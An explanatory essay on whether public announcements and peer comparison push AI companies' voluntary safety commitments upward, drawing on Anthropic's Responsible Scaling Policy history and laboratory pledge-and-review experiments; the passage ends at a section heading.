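# Do public announcements and peer comparison push voluntary AI safety commitments upward?

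## What a ratchet of voluntary safety commitments would be

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is an AI company's public promise to do something for safety, or refrain from something, when no law requires it to. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have made many pledges, including to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to guard them against theft, and in some cases to stop training a model that they cannot make safe. Outside groups compare these pledges and publish the results. Some people hope this process works as a ratchet, in which each company matches or exceeds what its rivals have announced and none weakens its own pledges.

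The answer matters to lawmakers as well as to the companies, because many rules for frontier AI began as company pledges. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a policy on how it would handle dangerous capabilities. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a similar document, and New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act contain comparable requirements. When it announced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) counted these laws among the policy's successes. The companies behind the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of July 2023 meant their promises to last only until regulation covered the same issues. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford compares this path with that of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices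 through industry associations and regulators later built formal rules on them. Lawmakers who borrow from industry practice will therefore start with stronger rules if pledges tend to rise than if they tend to weaken.

### Pledge, conduct and counterfactual

Arguments about pledges often confuse what a company promises, what it does, and what it would have done without the promise. Suppose a company promises 30 days of safety testing for each new model, carries out 20, and would have carried out 15 without the promise. It broke its promise, but the promise still added five days of testing. A rival that promises 10 days and carries out 20, as it would have done anyway, keeps its promise, but the promise has no effect on its testing. The first company has the higher commitment level, which is how demanding a pledge is, whether or not the company keeps it.

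Each kind of gap has occurred in practice. At the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, so their conduct fell short of the pledge. By contrast, Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in the first version of its policy that it had already committed to many of the measures for its current models, so that part of the policy could add little.

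Outsiders can sometimes compare promises with conduct, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) does for the pledges of 2023. But nobody can observe what a company would have done without its commitment. Anthropic reports that its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. The company is well placed to know this, but it also has an interest in believing it. The closest researchers can get to observing the effect of a pledge is to compare companies that made one with companies that did not, or to run laboratory experiments in which they decide who can make one.

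### A force and a stop

A mechanical ratchet is a toothed wheel that can be turned forward, with a catch that stops it from turning back. A ratchet of voluntary safety commitments would likewise need a force that raises commitment levels and a stop that prevents backsliding, which is the weakening or withdrawal of a commitment already made.

The best-known proposed force for pushing commitments upward is the "race to the top", the claim that a company can lead its rivals to adopt a safety practice by publicly adopting it first. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for publishing its policy. Peer comparison, which shows companies and the public how each firm compares with its rivals, might add to the pressure. The Paris climate agreement uses a formal version called "pledge and review", in which parties publicly set their own pledges and their peers then assess them.

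A general rise in safety commitments is weak evidence that public announcements and peer comparison push companies to promise more. Companies may all raise their commitments around the same time because models have become more dangerous or because a government has set a deadline. The evidence for imitation would be better if one company raised a commitment and a rival soon raised its own on the same point, with no shared deadline or new law to explain the timing. It would be better still if there were some sign that the rival would not have done so otherwise.

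Evidence that something stops companies from weakening their pledges has to come from times when they have a reason to weaken them, such as when a rival releases a strong new product or the government changes. Wildeford doubts that much stops them at present, since companies can withdraw pledges whenever they like and face few immediate repercussions. One of his examples is Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the commitment in early 2025, citing competition and the geopolitical situation.

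The force that pushes pledges up and the stop that keeps them from falling can each exist without the other. Without a stop, pledges rise while the public is paying attention and fall when it isn't, and without a force they stay where they began. Even a ratchet with both parts could raise pledges and hold them there without changing conduct.

### Safety frameworks and pause pledges

Most of the evidence on AI companies concerns safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and its first version shows how such a document works.

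Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. The next level set out a condition and what Anthropic would do if it was met.

A model belonged at level 3 if tests showed that access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. The first such danger Anthropic set out to measure was help with biological weapons. Anthropic had to pause training a level 3 model unless its security was strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could release the model only after leading experts had tried to extract dangerous help from it and failed.

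Anthropic promised to run the tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It aimed for them to trigger while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because this margin was wider than the gap between tests, a model should not have been able to become dangerous without triggering a test first.

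The duty to stop, or pause pledge, commits a developer to stop or delay training or release if safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. These commitments differ widely in strength. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest capability level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it left final decisions on release, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to its chief executive or a delegate.

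The first RSP also lacked a rule against weakening its commitments. Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps govern the company, if it published the change before acting on it. The company reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. These provisions made backsliding visible and somewhat laborious, and Anthropic has since revised the policy more than once.

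### The public goods game

Economists study the problem underneath all this with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money but the group gains most if all contribute. Take four players with 100 units each. Each decides how much to put into a common pot, and every unit in the pot pays 0.5 to every player, whoever put it there. A player who gives *g* therefore ends with

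100 − *g* + 0.5 × (the total that all four give).

A unit in the pot yields 2 units to the group and only half a unit to the giver. If nobody gives, each player ends with 100. If everybody gives everything, each ends with 200. Yet any single player does better by giving nothing, whatever the others do:

| Each of the other three gives | Payoff from giving 0 | Payoff from giving 100 |
|---|---|---|
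| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 175 | 125 |
| 100 | 250 | 200 |

In every row, a player earns 50 more by keeping the money. Four players who reason this way each finish with 100 instead of the 200 they could have had.

Not everyone plays this way. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average amount the other three players might give. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 percent entered zero in every line. Another 14 percent gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less.

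Conditional cooperators change the outcome because they have no fixed level of giving. If everyone in a group matches the others exactly, giving stays wherever it starts, high or low, and where it starts depends on what members expect of one another. A public announcement could raise giving in such a group if the others believed it and it raised those expectations.

But only four of the 44 students matched exactly over the whole range, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. In a follow-up study, *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), 140 students filled in the same table and also played ten rounds, with new groups in each round. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Simulations based on the results showed that partial matching was enough to produce the decline, even in a group with no outright free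 riders.

Suppose that players begin by giving 60 units each, and each then gives 80 percent of what the others gave on average in the previous round. By the tenth round they give about 8. If each gave 110 percent instead, they would reach the ceiling of 100 in the seventh round. A ratchet needs companies that exceed what others commit to, or outside pressure that makes ordinary companies do so. The experiments give little reason to expect companies to do this unprompted.

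It is unclear how far that applies to companies. The students were anonymous and could not build a reputation, and Fischbacher and colleagues predicted widespread free riding only in anonymous interactions. AI companies know who their rivals are, deal with them year after year, and act in view of customers, employees and governments.

### Where AI safety fits the game

The game fits best where companies share the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that choose how fast to develop, and assumes that a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. A company that slows down is like the player who puts a unit in the pot, because it bears the whole loss while most of the benefit goes to others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*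 (2026) makes the related point that safety spending is a cost rivals can undercut.

Gan's companies also compete for a prize that only one can win, so a company that slows down improves its rivals' chances. The public goods game has no such prize. Gan compares the risk of catastrophe when three companies race with the risk under a common rule on how much computing power each devotes to research. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. The shared danger accounts for the rest. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and depend on its assumptions, but they suggest that the public goods game may leave out about as much pressure as it captures.

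Another difference favours safety, because safety can also help sell a product. A bank will not buy a chatbot that leaks its customers' data. In the White House commitments of 2023, the companies described robust red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, as essential for "building successful products". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that the market or the fear of costly regulation can give companies some profit motive for safety, but warns that fierce competition may distort their calculations.

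A safety measure that attracts customers corresponds to a higher private return in the game. If players get back more than 1 unit for each unit they contribute, the dilemma disappears and even a selfish player contributes. Even below that point, the return can affect contributions. In the experiment reported in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, average contributions rose substantially as the return to each player went from 0.37 to 0.55, but hardly rose further once the return passed about 0.7.

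Safety measures probably lie all along this scale. Training a chatbot to refuse criminal requests protects the brand and may pay for itself, while pausing a training run for six months almost certainly would not. Anthropic, for example, met its level 3 requirements alone and at reasonable cost, but warned that the safeguards it had once sketched for higher levels might prove impossible without collective action. Costly pledges, especially pledges to pause, are therefore the better test of a ratchet than pledges on measures that customers already want, which companies might well have taken anyway.

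### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

- **July 21, 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **September 19, 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI company.
- **May 21, 2024:** Sixteen companies sign the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris.
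- **February 2025:** Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, release frameworks around the Paris summit.
- **September 29, 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

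## Why a company might keep a promise because it made it publicly

An AI company that privately decides to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready can change its mind without anyone outside knowing. If it has announced the decision, changing its mind may harm the company. How much depends on who believed the announcement and what they did as a result.

Recruits may be the most important audience for a company's public promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of a responsible practice they associated with it. A company can also lose staff over such practices. The State of AI describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. He found the safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors were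 moving, and he had left by the end of September.

Customers can give a company reasons both to keep a safety promise and to break it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results. But Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that Amodei said rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to sell against it. A biologist whose harmless questions are repeatedly blocked by a filter might be glad if the company broke its pledge.

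A company that offers a pledge in place of regulation gives officials a reason to regulate if it breaks the pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that Anthropic used its commitments to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more open to hard regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the aim had been to make such commitments easier to write into law.

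### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it and is not obliged to act on it. A costly signal is an act that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not mean it.

Suppose a reputation for care is worth 80 units to any AI company. A careful company and a careless one will both write a pledge, because they lose nothing by doing so, and readers can't use the pledge to tell them apart. If they hold back a finished model for four months, the careful company loses 50 units and the careless one loses 120. The careful company loses less because it wants some of that time for its safeguards anyway. Only the careful company gains by waiting, so the wait is evidence that a company is careful.

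Cheap talk can still carry information when the parties want the same thing. Two friends can agree by text where to meet because neither gains by lying. AI companies' interests only partly align, as in the public goods game, so each has a reason to promise more caution than it intends.

In October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. One was to hold back the general release of its Mythos-class models, which it first had in February, until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were in place. Before then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Constantin reports that Amodei thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

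A costly act is much better evidence of caution than a sentence in a policy, though the motive behind it can still be unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions on the list were expensive but thinks that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. A delay that a company would have chosen anyway for commercial or political reasons is weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

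### When keeping a pledge pays

A pledge costs almost nothing to write. It becomes costly later, when the company wants to do something the pledge rules out. Three quantities then matter: the cost of keeping the pledge, *C*; the chance that outsiders notice a breach, *q*; and the loss to the company if they do, *R*. A company that weighs only these will keep its pledge when

*C* < *q* × *R*.

If keeping a pledge costs a company 50 and a breach that comes to light costs it 200, keeping the pledge is cheaper only when the chance that outsiders notice a breach, *q*, is above 0.25. At *q* = 0.5, the expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 200 = 100, twice the cost of keeping the pledge. At *q* = 0.2, the expected loss is only 40, so the company would save 10 by breaking it.

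Competition affects the other side of the inequality, the cost of keeping the pledge (*C*). Suppose the pledge requires a five-month delay, and each month costs 10 while rivals are slow to release new models. If rivals speed up and customers can switch to better models, each month might cost 24, which raises *C* from 50 to 120. Keeping the pledge is then no longer in the company's interest, even though the company is as sincere as before and its audience is as watchful.

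| Situation | *C* | *q* | Expected loss from a breach (*R* = 200) | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rivals, even chance of detection | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | Keep |
| Slow rivals, breach hard to notice | 50 | 0.2 | 40 | Break |
| Fast rivals, even chance of detection | 120 | 0.5 | 100 | Break |
| Fast rivals, certain detection | 120 | 1 | 200 | Keep |

Anthropic has described something like the third row in its own business. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires a continuous series of overlapping releases. Keeping a pledge to pause would mean interrupting those releases.

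Outsiders may not notice when a company drops a promise, even from a published policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the promise was no longer in the policy. The main version history did not explicitly mention the removal, which appeared only in a marked-up document linked from the same page. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said the company follows a defined process for changes. Anthropic also said it had set capability thresholds for level 4, but these did not include the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised.

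Outsiders also have to be able to recognise a breach. They can see that a company has released a model, but the company itself judges whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that costly consequences gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, so raising *C* can lower *q*. Two provisions of the current policy help raise *q*: staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and a third party reviews compliance once a year, though only with the main procedural commitments.

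*R* also varies. A company that nobody trusts has little reputation to lose, and a company whose rivals have all broken similar pledges may lose little by breaking its own, since disappointed staff and customers have no better company to turn to. The condition also leaves out conscience, and leaders who care about safety for its own sake will keep some pledges even when the condition isn't met.

### The internal forcing function

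A pledge may change what a company does before anyone is tempted to break it. Anthropic hoped that the RSP would be an "internal forcing function" that pushed a large and growing organisation to build safeguards in time, by making them a requirement for training and launching models.

Early work lowers the cost that remains when the company decides whether to keep its pledge. Suppose that building safeguards accounts for 35 of the 50 units of *C*, and the company has already spent them. The remaining 15 units are less than the expected loss of 40 even when the chance of detection is 0.2, so the company keeps a pledge it would have broken if it had left all the work to the last moment. But a company can't bear most of the cost of a pause in advance, because nearly all of it comes during the pause, while rivals continue their work.

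Anthropic's main example is its level 3 safeguards. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began work on them when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. It then applied them to Claude Opus 4 without having established that this model required them. By then, its policy required the stricter standard unless Anthropic could determine that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so it had to apply that standard when it was unsure.

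The new safeguards included the classifiers for weapons material, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. They mainly target "universal jailbreaks", attacks that reliably extract long chains of weapons instructions, and are not designed to block single facts such as the formula for sarin. The classifiers needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

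Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to a model's weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic says that building this control forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems.

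All this shows that Anthropic did the work, but the claim that it did so because of the pledge is the company's own assessment. Mowshowitz, reviewing the same record, describes the resulting safeguards as only modestly stronger. Anthropic notes that some other companies have also built classifiers against biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic or responded to the same danger, and in the second case Anthropic might have built its own without a pledge. Anthropic's account is still plausible, because the classifiers annoyed some customers and cost money to run, and a written requirement would have helped employees who supported them win arguments inside the company.

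It is less clear that the method works for expensive safeguards. Anthropic never fully defined the standards for level 4, and its policy now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The company hopes these goals will push it to act as hard commitments would. Mowshowitz expects them to help somewhat but doubts that missing a goal would look bad enough to motivate the company as much as the threat of having to stop.

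### What Anthropic lost in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors went ahead. This is the closest the AI industry has come to a direct test of *R*, because a prominent company publicly withdrew its best-known promise.

After Anthropic changed its RSP, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Semafor, a board member explaining the change used the same image for what the company no longer wanted to do. Habryka thought the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but he wanted Anthropic held accountable for breaking its promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI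 companies, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

The damage among these critics was still evident in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed the change among nine complaints against Anthropic, as Mowshowitz recounts. Amodei was still defending the change as necessary for flexibility.

The employees whose reactions Mowshowitz collected mostly defended the decision. Thomas felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version but considered the new one an improvement. He also conceded that he and colleagues had shown poor judgement in presenting the earlier commitments as more ironclad than they were.

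People who assess safety policies for a living each had mixed views. Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative view but became more positive as they studied the new reporting requirements. They noted that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and that the pause pledge had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually without any single moment that raises alarm.

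Customers kept buying from Anthropic after the change. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the change. Growth then slowed, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to models that compared poorly with those of rivals.

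Investors were not deterred either. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that on May 28, three months after dropping the pledge, the company announced $65 billion in new funding at a valuation of $965 billion. By the autumn, estimates of its value at a stock market listing ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

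We can't conclude that *R* was zero, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned or raised if it had kept the pledge. One percent of its May valuation is almost $10 billion, more than twice its 2025 revenue, but a loss of that size would be impossible to detect in a single negotiated price. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) lists other events from the same six months: the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model and then released it, and the White House shut down the company's flagship models. Any of these could have influenced customers and investors more than a change to a policy document.

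The figures do rule out a commercial penalty large and rapid enough to show despite such fast growth. Anthropic visibly lost credibility with people who care about AI safety, including some of the researchers it wants to hire. That may still hurt the company, but the effect would take years to show. Anthropic's decision is also weak evidence. If its leaders reasoned as in the condition, they expected to lose less by dropping the pledge than by keeping it, but they also believed that falling behind would be bad for safety, which the condition leaves out.

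### Open revision and its price

Anthropic changed its policy in public, before it had to choose between pausing and breaching its pledge. Williams and Freund compare this with two alternatives. The company could have kept the pledge, paused, and fallen behind. Or it could have kept the pledge on paper and used an escape clause in the old policy, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer the open change, because a pledge that a company will not follow in practice misleads everyone who relies on it.

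Ó hÉigeartaigh replies that people need commitments for when circumstances turn unfavourable, since a company hardly needs one to do what is easy. If a company can revise a pledge as soon as it becomes hard to keep, nobody can plan around it. The title of Tech Trenches' critical piece, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, suggests that the company kept only the promises that weren't too expensive. Yudkowsky said much the same of the whole industry. As far as he could recall, AI companies that promised an expensive safety measure for later had nearly always reneged when the time came.

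The condition shows why both sides are partly right. Let *V* be what a company loses by openly revising a pledge. The company can keep the pledge at cost *C*, break it secretly at an expected cost of *q* × *R*, or revise it at cost *V*. If *q* × *R* is 100 and *V* is 60, the company keeps its pledge when *C* is 50 but revises it when *C* is 80. Better monitoring will not prevent the revision, because raising *q* increases only the expected cost of a secret breach.

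If the public instead treats an honest revision as harshly as a secret breach, with *V* at 200, a company facing a *C* of 120 does best by breaking its pledge secretly. The useful range for *V* lies between *C* and *q* × *R*, high enough that companies keep pledges they can manage and low enough that those that can't will say so. When rivals push *C* above *q* × *R*, that range disappears and no treatment of honest revisions can save the pledge, although lenient treatment can still lead the company to disclose the change.

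Mowshowitz in effect argues for a *V* in this range. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but insists that it should still face consequences for having made them. He would also call what remains "intentions" rather than "commitments". The policy has kept changing, and by July 8, 2026, it had reached Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

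He also promised to say publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's pledge to pause had been dropped nine months before the announcement. Earlier in November, ABC News had reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). How much the pause costs the company will depend on how long it lasts and what its rivals release in the meantime.

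## Experiments on public pledges and peer review

Researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to make pledges or be graded by their rivals. Economists can randomly assign volunteers in a laboratory, and many have done so to study climate negotiations. The pledge-and-review system of the 2015 Paris Agreement requires countries to report progress on their self-chosen emission targets to experts and to one another, and to periodically assess progress toward their common goal. As in the public goods game, each country bears the full cost of its own cuts, while every country benefits from them.

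The agreement's record can't show whether peer review works, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) therefore ran a small experimental version of the agreement and compared groups with and without a review.

### Pledges, chips and school grades

The 195 participants were students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of five. Each had five black chips worth €0.10 apiece and 15 red chips worth €1 apiece, and could contribute any of them. The black chips stood for ordinary ways of cutting emissions and the red ones for expensive technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air, though the instructions did not mention the climate.

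Each contributed chip, black or red, paid €0.05 to every player. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" was certain and cost every player €20. Above 50, each further chip cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it had to contribute red ones too to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

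Above 50 chips, each extra chip saved every player €0.40 on average, in addition to the €0.05 payment. The group therefore gained 5 × €0.45 = €2.25 from a red chip that cost €1, but the giver got back only €0.45. Each player finished with €24 if everybody gave everything and €14.50 if everybody kept everything.

Before contributing, the players proposed targets for the group's total, and the median proposal became the group's target. Each player then pledged an amount. Everyone saw all the targets and pledges, but nobody had to honour them. The players then contributed in two stages, and could see each other's first contributions before making their second.

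In three of the four versions of the game, the players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient. Depending on the version, they gave grades after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or after the second stage. The group saw each player's average grade, but the grades did not affect earnings. The students played for real only once, after three practice rounds, so grades given at the end could affect contributions only because players expected them.

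In every version, pledges fell short of the target on average and contributions fell short of the pledges. Review raised pledges in all three versions that had it, although the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak. It significantly raised targets when the grades came before or after the contributions. Review had less effect on contributions. Grading before or midway through them made no statistically significant difference to the amount given. With grading at the end, groups gave 19 percent more, about 69 chips instead of 58, and the average chance of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 percent.

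A fall of that size would matter a great deal if it were real. But each of the two versions compared had only ten groups, and the P value was .112, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in nine even if review had no effect. Contributions also varied widely. Among the groups that graded at the end, one gave 25 chips and another gave 95. The experiment is too small to show whether review raises contributions.

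### How a target turns into a contribution

Barrett and Dannenberg used regressions to trace how review could have affected contributions. They found a direct effect only on the targets that players proposed. Anything further had to pass through a series of links:

| One more chip in ... | Goes with ... |
|---|---|
| the group's target | 0.21 more chips in a player's own pledge |
| the others' average pledge | 0.51 more chips that the player expects each of them to give |
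| the player's own pledge | 0.31 more chips given |
| what the player expects of the others | 0.77 more chips given |

Grading raised proposed targets by about 13 chips, whether it came before or after the contributions. If a group's target rises by that much, the links imply that each player pledges about 2.7 chips more, expects about 1.4 more from each of the others, and gives about 1.9 more. This rough calculation leaves out effects too small to tell apart from zero, some of them negative. The researchers assigned only the grading at random, so players who pledged more may have given more because they had always intended to.

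Expectations had the strongest link to giving, as one would expect of conditional cooperators. But even an announcement that others believe may not be enough, as a comparison of the best and worst groups shows:

| Average for each group | Gave 75 or more (11 groups) | Gave 51 to 74 (22 groups) | Gave 50 or fewer (6 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 93.6 | 91.4 | 85.3 |
| Total pledged | 91.4 | 84.6 | 74.5 |
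| Expected from each other player, out of 20 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 11.9 |
| Given by each player in the first stage | 12.6 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Players who gave 5 or fewer in the first stage | 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.66 |

Every group that gave a lot had pledged a lot, but so had some groups that gave little. Even the six worst groups had pledged about 75 chips on average, 50% more than the most that any of them gave. A player who means to give little can still pledge a lot because the pledge costs nothing, while players who mean to give a lot have little reason to hide it. A low pledge is therefore better evidence of what someone will do than a high one.

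In the worst groups, most of the losses began when one or two players gave almost nothing in the first stage. The others saw this and gave less in the second stage, so the group lost more than the chips the free riders withheld. For the same reason, early action that others could see was associated with success.

The players' basis for grading changed during the game. Before anyone had contributed, players who pledged more got better grades, because pledges were the only thing to judge. Midway through, only actual contributions affected grades. At the end, if two players had contributed the same amount, the one who had pledged more tended to get the worse grade. Reviewers who read only a company's published policy are in the same position as the early graders, who rewarded larger pledges.

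### When others can refuse a pledge

A stricter form of review gave better results. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) had 310 participants in Auckland play 20 rounds in pairs, randomly matched each round. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to each player. In the ordinary version, contributions took effect at once. In the main review version, players made pledges and then voted on them. If both approved, the computer carried out the pledges exactly; otherwise, each player kept all 12 units.

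Contributions averaged 5.5 units with this review and 2.6 without it, even counting refused pledges as zero. Earnings were about 10 percent higher with review. Contributions held steady over the 20 rounds with review but declined without it, as they usually do in such games.

If one player pledges all 12 units, the other pledges 6, and both approve, the generous player ends with 13.5 units and the other with 19.5. If the generous player refuses, he loses 1.5 units and the other loses 7.5. Generous players can therefore threaten stingy ones with a much larger loss than they would take themselves. Conditional cooperators can also pledge a lot without risk, because they can refuse if their partner offers too little. Given how participants voted, pledging nothing earned the least on average and pledging 8 units earned the most.

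In Magdeburg, a player could make a large pledge, watch the others contribute and then give nothing, and get a bad grade for it. In Auckland, nobody could break an approved pledge, and a dissatisfied reviewer could cancel the whole deal. The Auckland experiment can't separate the effect of making pledges binding from the effect of letting players refuse them, because its players always had both.

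An AI company that thinks a rival's safety policy is too weak can criticise it but can't vote it down, and nobody enforces the policies that companies adopt. The nearest equivalent to a vote with enforcement would be a joint agreement that took effect only once every company had accepted the others' terms, and that somebody then enforced.

Lippert and Tremewan tested a simplified form of the theory in Harstad's *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (2022). Each party proposes only its own contribution, and all must approve the full set of pledges. If anyone refuses, they try again after a delay. If a party expects a deal worth 100 next time, and the delay reduces that value by 5 percent, it will accept anything worth at least 95 today. The others know this, so they can trim their pledges and still win approval. The same reasoning applies to the trimmed pledges, so the only stable pledges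 are those that each party would have chosen without negotiation.

Harstad's solution depends on uncertainty. If nobody knows how patient the others will be when they vote, even a small cut in a pledge might lead someone to refuse. To avoid the delay, each party acts as if it gave some weight, *w*, to the others' payoffs. In Harstad's simplest example, two parties each receive

(the other's contribution) − ½ × (own contribution)².

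The parties would do best together if each gave 1, for a payoff of 0.5 each. If they are alike, each gives at most *w* in a stable outcome. Without uncertainty, *w* is zero and so are the contributions. If *w* is one half, each gives 0.5 and receives 0.375, three quarters of the best joint result. The weight *w* falls when the parties tend to be patient at the same times, because the others then don't much mind the delay that a refusal could cause.

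In the laboratory, uncertainty lowered pledges, although the theory predicted it would raise them. When players knew what they would get after a refusal, the theory predicted pledges of at most 2 units, but the average was 7.6. When that amount was random and players learned it only after pledging, the theory predicted pledges of the full 12, but the average was 6.2. Some players approved their partner's pledge even though they would have earned more by refusing, so the threat of refusal was weaker than the theory assumed. Players in the uncertain version still earned more than those who had no review.

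### Pledges that ask for nothing

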